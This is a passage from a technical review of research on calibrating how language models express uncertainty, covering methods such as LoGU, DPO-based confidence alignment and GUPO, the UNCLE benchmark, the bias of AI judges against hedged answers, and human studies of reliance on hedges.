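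This division has practical advantages. One trained model can serve both a schoolchild and a lawyer, and reinforcement learning cannot reduce the wording to a single stock phrase. But the fluent hedges don't show that preference training taught a model to hedge, which is the aim of LoGU. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the two-stage system gave the name Sophia Lin, with a note that it was not very confident. FUT, which trains the model to write the hedge itself, once produced an answer saying it was "quite likely" that the producer was unknown to it.

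Three graduate students compared the two methods on 120 examples. They preferred the rewritten answers 98% of the time for both diversity and naturalness, 96% for suitability to the context and 95% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. The students agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most of this preference probably comes from the rewriting model, which had a varied list of hedges and a description of the audience. The students did not test whether readers could infer the intended confidence.

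### Direct Confidence Alignment: DPO on the number

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, apply DPO to the same problem. A model answers a multiple-choice question and states its confidence as a percentage. Its internal confidence is the probability it assigned to the letter it chose, so no resampling is needed. The preferred answer in each training pair is a copy of the original with the stated percentage replaced by this probability, and the rejected answer is the original.

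The table averages four datasets, with gaps between stated and internal confidence in percentage points:

| Model | Rank correlation: before | After | Average gap: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 23.0 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 38.7 | 44.0 |

Only Gemma improved on both measures. Zhang and colleagues warn that its stated and internal confidence were mostly above 90% before training, so training may simply have pushed both towards 100%.

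The way DPO uses such pairs may explain the failures. Take questions that the model cannot tell apart, and let *f*(*i*) be the share of them where the internal confidence is *i*. The losing number comes from the model's own habits, π<sub>ref</sub>. Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation for numerical tags, the trained model writes *i* with probability

$$\pi(i)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\left(\frac{f(i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

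This equals *f* only if β = 1. Suppose a model states 90% on 8 in 10 of these questions and 50% on the rest, while its internal confidence is 90% on 7 in 10 and 50% on the rest. The correction needed is small, but with β = 0.1 the model would state 50% about 98% of the time.

Mistral's results are consistent with such an overshoot. On one dataset, its average gap grew from 20 to 52 points. The gaps had a standard deviation of only 23 points, so most of the error must be a shift in one direction. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

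### SAGE and GUPO: training only the uncertainty wording

Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that a pair of answers cannot show how widely a model's answers vary. They therefore compute one uncertainty target from a whole group of *K* sampled answers. The similarity of two answers combines the closeness of their wording with a check on whether they give the same final result:

$$K_{ij}=(\text{similarity of wording})^{a}\,\bigl(\ell+(1-\ell)\,[\text{same result}]\bigr)^{b}$$

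The bracket is 1 when two answers give the same result and 0 otherwise, which prevents options "A" and "B" from counting as near-synonyms. The floor ℓ keeps different results from counting as wholly unrelated, and *a* and *b* set the weight of each part. SAGE then computes the entropy of this table of similarities, scaled from 0 (all answers alike) to 1 (all unrelated).

SAGE's uncertainty score is not the probability of an error. If ten answers split evenly between two results, and the two groups are completely dissimilar, the score is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. A model that learned to express this score would sound about 70% confident in an answer it gives half the time.

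The training method, *Group-Uncertainty Preference Optimization* (GUPO), changes only the wording of the uncertainty. Each sampled response consists of an answer *z<sub>i</sub>* and an uncertainty statement *v<sub>i</sub>*. Statements closer to the target get a larger weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the loss for a question *x* is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\log\pi_\theta(v_i\mid x,z_i)$$

The answer appears only as context, so this loss never rewards the model for giving a different answer. This avoids the problem in LACIE, where some preference pairs favour a wrong answer because it sounds suitably doubtful.

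Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GUPO and measured accuracy on the half of its answers with the lowest stated uncertainty. Accuracy was 65% on TriviaQA, compared with 57% for the best competing method, and 57% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, compared with 46%. On mathematics the two tied at 74%. When GUPO's target was semantic entropy, which groups answers by general meaning, the MMLU-Pro figure dropped from 57% to 18%.

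### Consistent errors and the choice of target

SAGE's results show that agreement among samples is some evidence of truth, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be "stable but wrong". Suppose a model makes 100 claims that it repeats in every sample, and 80 of them are true. A faithful model would state all 100 with full confidence, while a factually calibrated one would give each claim 80% confidence. Readers couldn't tell which 20 claims are false in either case, but only the 80% confidence would let them know to expect errors.

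On these claims, the faithful model has a Brier loss of 0.20, and the factually calibrated model has a loss of 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the sampled confidence (100%) and the accuracy (80%). Faithfulness and factual calibration therefore conflict only to the extent that the sampled confidence is miscalibrated.

The best argument for faithfulness is that its labels can be made without knowing the correct answer. They are therefore available for questions that no encyclopedia covers, and a fact checker's mistakes don't affect them. Faithful hedges also show readers when a model is guessing. If it gives a different year of death each time it is asked, a faithful answer hedges the year, even when the stated year is correct.

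However, "the model's own confidence" is less definite than it sounds, since Gani and colleagues' three estimates of it disagree. A model can also become perfectly faithful by giving the same answer every time and sounding certain, which would make its errors harder to notice. An accurate report of the model's consistency is of little use to readers unless its consistent answers are more likely to be true.

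There is little evidence on whether training for faithful wording harms factual calibration, or the reverse. *MetaFaith* found that more faithful wording went with worse factual calibration in some models. Liu and Cohan suggest that the two could be compatible, because the average confidence behind a hedge rose with accuracy across datasets (the correlation was at least 0.6 in eight of 13 models). But this compares easy datasets with hard ones, so it doesn't show whether hedges separate true claims from false ones. Liu and colleagues say that RLMF preserves factual calibration, but their Brier score tests the sampled confidence, not the number the reader sees. That score was better than under standard RL for two models and worse for the other two.

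Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They measure how much a model's sampled answers vary, then use questions with known answers to convert that measure into a probability of error without changing the ranking. If answers with almost no variation are wrong 20% of the time, the target for all of them becomes 20%. They then use GRPO to train the model to state this target. The stated uncertainty is no longer strictly faithful, because a model whose answers never vary still learns to express some doubt.

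On trivia and search questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached an ECE of 0.072 with this target and 0.157 with a Brier reward based on correctness alone. The AUROC was slightly lower with this target, at 0.82 against 0.83. On arithmetic problems, which were not in the training data, the ECE was 0.03 with this target and 0.33 with the Brier reward, and the AUROC was nearly equal. The Brier baseline may have been weak, since Rewarding Doubt did much better on TriviaQA with a similar reward. Still, the experiment suggests that developers can combine the two signals, using variation among the model's own answers to rank its confidence and correctness to set the scale, if they have an answer key for a sample of questions. Jenane and colleagues tested only short answers from one model, so it is unclear whether one conversion would suit both the birthplaces and the dates in a biography.

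## Measurement and human studies: how hedged text is scored and read

In LoGU's tests, models can include different facts in their answers to the same question. One model may hedge a date of birth in a biography while another hedges the name of a school, so it is hard to tell which of them hedges better. Yang and colleagues later built UNCLE, a benchmark whose questions list the facts an answer has to cover.

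### UNCLE: the same facts in short and long answers

UNCLE has about 3,900 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. The correct answers come from Wikidata, a public database. One long question asks for a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta* that includes its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Six short questions ask for the same facts one at a time.

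To find out which facts a model knows, the researchers ask it each short question five times and count a fact as known if at least one reply is correct. GPT-4o then labels each fact in the model's actual answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

Five measures follow from these labels. Take 50 facts, of which a model knows 29, and three invented ways of answering:

- Model A states all 29 known facts correctly, hedges one unknown fact and gets the other 20 wrong.
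- Model B hedges 15 unknown facts and 5 known ones, states the other 24 known facts correctly and gets 6 unknown ones wrong.
- Model C hedges everything.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain accuracy (hedges that fall on unknown facts) | 1/1 = 100% | 15/20 = 75% | 21/50 = 42% |
| Unknown facts that the model hedges | 1/21 = 5% | 15/21 = 71% | 100% |
| Known facts that it states correctly | 100% | 24/29 = 83% | 0% |
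| Factual accuracy (flat statements that are correct) | 29/49 = 59% | 24/30 = 80% | – |
| Expression accuracy (known facts stated correctly plus unknown facts hedged, out of all facts) | 30/50 = 60% | 39/50 = 78% | 42% |

Model A scores highest on uncertain accuracy, one of LoGU's two main measures, but the second row shows that it left twenty errors unmarked. LoGU trains models to raise the score in that row, whereas FactAlign doesn't teach hedging and could improve a model's scores only through the facts the model states correctly.

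### What prompting and training changed

Yang and colleagues first told ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. In long answers, no model hedged more than 6% of the facts it did not know, and the few hedges were often no better placed than random ones. Random hedging would get an uncertain accuracy equal to the share of facts the model did not know, which can be calculated from the published scores. This share is 38% for Llama-3-8B, whose hedges scored 41%. The share and score are 15% and 14% for GPT-4, and 25% and 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the larger open models did better (Llama-3-70B scored 40%, against 23% for random hedging).

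The researchers then tried examples in the prompt and three kinds of training, each a round of SFT followed by DPO. UNCLE itself supplied no training data. The results for Llama-3-8B's long answers, in percent, were:

| Method | Known facts stated correctly | Unknown facts hedged | Uncertain accuracy | Expression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 81.6 | 1.1 | 41.2 | 50.7 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 75.8 | 12.5 | 64.0 | 51.5 |
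| Training on short answers | 73.7 | 13.4 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Training on a mixture | 65.7 | 34.2 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Training on long answers (LoGU's recipe) | 57.6 | 40.7 | 59.6 | 51.1 |

The prompt with examples gives the highest uncertain accuracy, but the model still hedges only one-eighth of the unknown facts, much like model A.

LoGU's recipe taught Llama to hedge, but it also greatly reduced the number of correct statements the model made without hedging. For every 1,000 facts, the published percentages imply about 250 more hedges, 190 fewer correct flat statements and 60 fewer incorrect ones. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Llama lost about three correct flat statements for each incorrect one removed, which is why its expression accuracy hardly changed. Mistral-7B did better, as its correct and incorrect flat statements each fell by roughly 120 and its expression accuracy rose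 from 46.9% to 52.0%.

The scoring partly explains this. When UNCLE scores long answers, GPT-4o marks a fact as incorrect if the paragraph leaves it out. LoGU's training examples delete many false claims, and LoGU's own measures don't penalise such omissions, while UNCLE's do.

The rule for "known" is also generous, since one correct reply out of five is enough. A model that gets a fact right one time in five has a 67% chance of meeting it, so UNCLE will usually count a hedge on that fact as a mistake, even though a reader would surely want the hedge. Some of the known facts that the trained models hedged may have been of this kind.

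Training on long answers also helped with short questions, raising Llama's expression accuracy from 55.8% to 65.0%, but training on short answers helped little with long answers. Most experiments on numerical confidence used short questions, so their results may not carry over to biographies.

### Turning a hedge into a number

UNCLE treats every hedge alike, but computing an ECE or a faithfulness score from words requires deciding how much confidence a word like "probably" expresses. Researchers often use a language model to estimate this, and they checked one widely used prompt against human ratings of only 18 phrases.

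Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected a much larger set. Four commercial models wrote answers to 200 questions at five levels of confidence, and crowdworkers rated the confidence of 10,000 of their sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. The researchers then trained a small model, the "mapper", to predict a sentence's average rating. Its typical error on the test sentences is 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt and 17 for GPT-5 with the earlier decisiveness prompt. (These are square roots of the published mean squared errors.) Measures such as cMFG rely on a judge of this sort. Random errors partly average out over many answers, but a judge that consistently scores "I believe" too high would distort every comparison between a model that uses the phrase often and one that doesn't.

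The test set makes the task look easier than it is. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for the intended level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000, and then kept only the 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, since a few workers gave 100 to outright refusals, but others must have reflected honest disagreement. Tao and colleagues concede that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", and that an average hides this difference.

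The mapper puts hedges and numerical confidence on the same scale, so the two can be compared. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's hedges barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones even when the prompt asked for hedging (an AUROC of 0.53), while its numerical confidence did so fairly well (0.72). Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.82 for hedges and 0.49 for numbers. Whether models express uncertainty better in words or in numbers therefore seems to depend on the model.

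Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge according to how much its sampled answers varied. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one dataset and from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. They used SFT rather than DPO because they wanted the model to express its own uncertainty, not to learn which uncertain tones people prefer. That concern is fair for pairs chosen by annotators, but it applies less to LoGU, where a fact check determines the preferred answer.

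### A hedge as a range of readings

Yeh and colleagues use a Beta distribution to describe the probabilities that readers take from each sentence. This is a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β. The average reading is α/(α + β). The sum α + β, called the concentration, is high when readers agree.

Their measure, *faithfulness divergence*, is meant to capture how surprised readers would be to learn the truth. (It compares wording with correctness, so it is closer to factual calibration than to faithful calibration.) Let *S* be the distribution of readings. If the claim turns out true, one adds 1 to α, and if it turns out false, one adds 1 to β, which gives an updated distribution *S*\*. Then

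$$\mathrm{FD}=(\alpha+\beta)\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(S^*\,\|\,S\bigr)$$

For a phrase that readers take on average to mean 75%, the formula gives:

| Concentration | Divergence if the claim is false | If it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (readers disagree widely) | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 0.15 |
| 20 (readers mostly agree) | 1.44 | 0.16 |

A false claim gets a higher divergence when its wording is clear. This fits the idea of divergence as surprise, but a model could then lower its divergence by choosing phrases that readers interpret differently. In a test by Yeh and colleagues, wrong answers in fairly confident but ambiguous wording had an average divergence of 0.49, lower than the 0.55 for correct answers in clearly doubtful wording.

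The measure also favours too much caution. When readers agree closely, the divergence for a false claim approaches half the odds that the wording conveys, and for a true claim it approaches half the inverse of those odds. The average divergence is therefore lowest when the wording conveys the square root of the true odds. For claims that are true 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), this is wording that readers interpret as 75% (3 to 1). Yeh and colleagues state that the divergence is a diagnostic tool, not a proper scoring rule or a training objective, and this calculation supports their warning.

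Three small language models, instead of people, served as the readers for measuring the divergence. The models saw samples of the human ratings from Tao and colleagues, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human averages, which is good. But the new element here is the spread of readings, and agreement on averages doesn't establish that the models disagree with each other where people do.

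### AI judges and hedged answers

Language models also decide whether answers are correct, and their verdicts feed into benchmarks and preference data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether a hedge changes the verdict. The researchers took 2,000 answers that people had already marked as right or wrong and added common hedges or strengtheners without changing the content. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to mark. The table gives the share of correct answers from GPT-4 that each judge accepted:

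| Judge | No marker | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it had accepted before hedges were added. GPT-4-turbo was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers. Human judges marked 100 answers in each version and agreed with the original labels 87.3% of the time without hedges and 87.0% with them.

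Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", come close to a refusal. A judge that must choose between "correct" and "incorrect" might reasonably treat such an answer as an abstention. UNCLE avoids this problem by letting GPT-4o label a fact as uncertain.

Comparisons between two answers matter more for preference training. GPT-4o picked the correct answer over a wrong one 93.3% of the time when neither was hedged, and 88.3% when only the correct one was. Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it chose the wrong answer more often than not. In another test, Llama-3-70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them.

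This bias is much larger than the one Zhou and colleagues found among human annotators, who chose hedged texts about 47% of the time. A developer who replaces annotators with an AI judge of this kind could therefore train a model to stop hedging more quickly. The tested judges are all from 2024 or earlier, and the larger Llama was far less sensitive than the smaller one, so current judges may do better.

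### Relying on an assistant called Marvin

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* gave participants in its human study the reference answer. Ordinary readers have no reference answer and must decide whether to believe the text. Zhou and colleagues studied that decision with a game about little-known capital cities. An AI agent called Marvin offers an answer, and the player either relies on it or chooses to look it up later.

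In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of each answer, such as "I think it's". They relied on 89% of strengtheners, 86% of plain statements and 10% of hedges. Individual phrases varied a lot:

| Opening | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
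| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I know it's | 100% |

Each person accounts for 4 points, so small differences are not meaningful. Still, dictionaries treat "probable" and "likely" as near-synonyms, yet 6 people relied on one and 17 on the other. A hedge that a benchmark scores as well placed may therefore affect readers quite differently depending on which of the two words the model picks.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one cost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. When Marvin's wording always matched its correctness, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In the other two groups, five of the first twenty answers had misleading wording:

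| Marvin's early fault | Right choices in the miscalibrated rounds | Right choices in later rounds, with accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded sure of five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded unsure of five correct answers | 66% | 98% |

Too much hedging did more damage at first, but players recovered from it completely. They did not fully recover from too much confidence, even during thirty rounds with accurate wording. If this holds outside the game, a model that is confidently wrong a few times early on will make its later hedges and assurances less useful. However, the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to filter out careless ones, which could also have removed people who found the wording hard to interpret.

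### Medical questions and first-person hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger, preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine and could follow links to sources. These answers had either no hedges, first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…").

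People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. A follow-up analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. This gives some reason to prefer "I am not sure whether" to "it is not clear whether", though it doesn't prove that impersonal hedges fail. LoGU's training answers contain both kinds.

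Kim and colleagues chose at random which responses carried a hedge, so hedges appeared on both correct and incorrect answers. The gain therefore probably came from hedges making people more careful in general, which helps when enough of the answers are wrong, rather than from hedges marking the errors. The experiment is good evidence that people react to hedges, but it doesn't test whether they benefit from hedges placed on the answers more likely to be wrong.

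### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, given only the question and the model's explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from its token probabilities.

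With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were correct. They were also worse than the models' internal confidence at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Preference training can lengthen answers, as FactAlign did for Gemma-2B, so it may also raise readers' confidence through length, even without adding strengtheners.

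In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the model for explanations at three levels of stated confidence and three lengths. People's estimates followed the wording. Both gaps narrowed for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. This is the best human evidence here that informative hedges help people judge individual answers, because people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones and didn't just change how much they trusted the system.

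The hedges in this study came from a prompt that used the model's token probabilities. A model trained with LoGU must put its hedges in the right places on its own, which is harder. The researchers also picked questions to cover all levels of confidence evenly, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Hedges are more useful on such questions than on easy ones.

### Marking smaller pieces of an answer

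*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared uncertainty information for single tokens, for relations within the answer and for the output as a whole. Its results give some reason to doubt that more precise warnings are more useful, which is the assumption behind hedging claim by claim.

Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. Perhaps people took the unmarked words as confirmed. With marks on relations, people clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information, but they did not agree with it more. Marks on relations and marks on the whole output both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

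These were explicit uncertainty displays, not hedges in running text, so the results may not transfer to a LoGU biography. But the risk is plausible there too, because a reader who sees "I am not sure when she was born" may conclude that the model has checked everything else. In UNCLE, more than half of the unknown facts still come without a hedge.

### Do hedges make people reject correct answers?

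The human studies seem to conflict on whether hedging leads people to pass up correct answers. Marvin's players chose to look up about nine in ten hedged answers, which earned them nothing in the scored rounds even when the answer was correct. In LACIE's small human study, people accepted almost as many correct answers after the model was trained as before. The tasks explain part of the difference. Looking something up is a sensible response to a hedge, and it earns nothing in Marvin's game only because the game gives no credit for finding the right answer later. LACIE's training also tied the wording of answers to their correctness, so fewer of the hedges fell on correct answers.

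The less reliably a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones, the more correct answers it must hedge to cover its errors. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found that the AUROC of confidence signals mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. For example, if a model gets 75 of 100 answers right, has an AUROC of 0.79, and hedges enough answers to cover 20 of its 25 errors, it will also hedge about 29 correct answers, assuming its scores for right and for wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Most of its hedges then fall on correct answers, even though it hedges only the answers with the lowest confidence scores.

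Whether readers gain from this depends on what an error costs them. Take a reader who trusts every flat answer and looks up every hedged one:

| Points lost by relying on a wrong answer | Score if nothing is hedged | Score with these hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in Marvin's game) | 50 | 41 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 |

This calculation is not from any of the papers. In the game, the reader would be better off without the hedges, because a hedged answer still has a 59% chance of being right and relying on an answer is worthwhile when that chance is above 50%. The hedges would be well worth having for a reader who faced three times the penalty for errors. The same hedging can't suit both readers, which is an argument for stating probabilities, as linguistic calibration does.

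Benchmarks can't settle such questions, since they test only whether a hedge is in the right place according to a chosen judge. Experiments with people measure what readers do, but in settings that researchers control. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice, and points out that records of real conversations contain what users write next but rarely what they believe or decide. All the experiments with verbal hedges above used questions with a single answer. None of them asked people to find the false claims in a whole biography with six hedges and six unmarked errors, which is the situation that LoGU and UNCLE are about.
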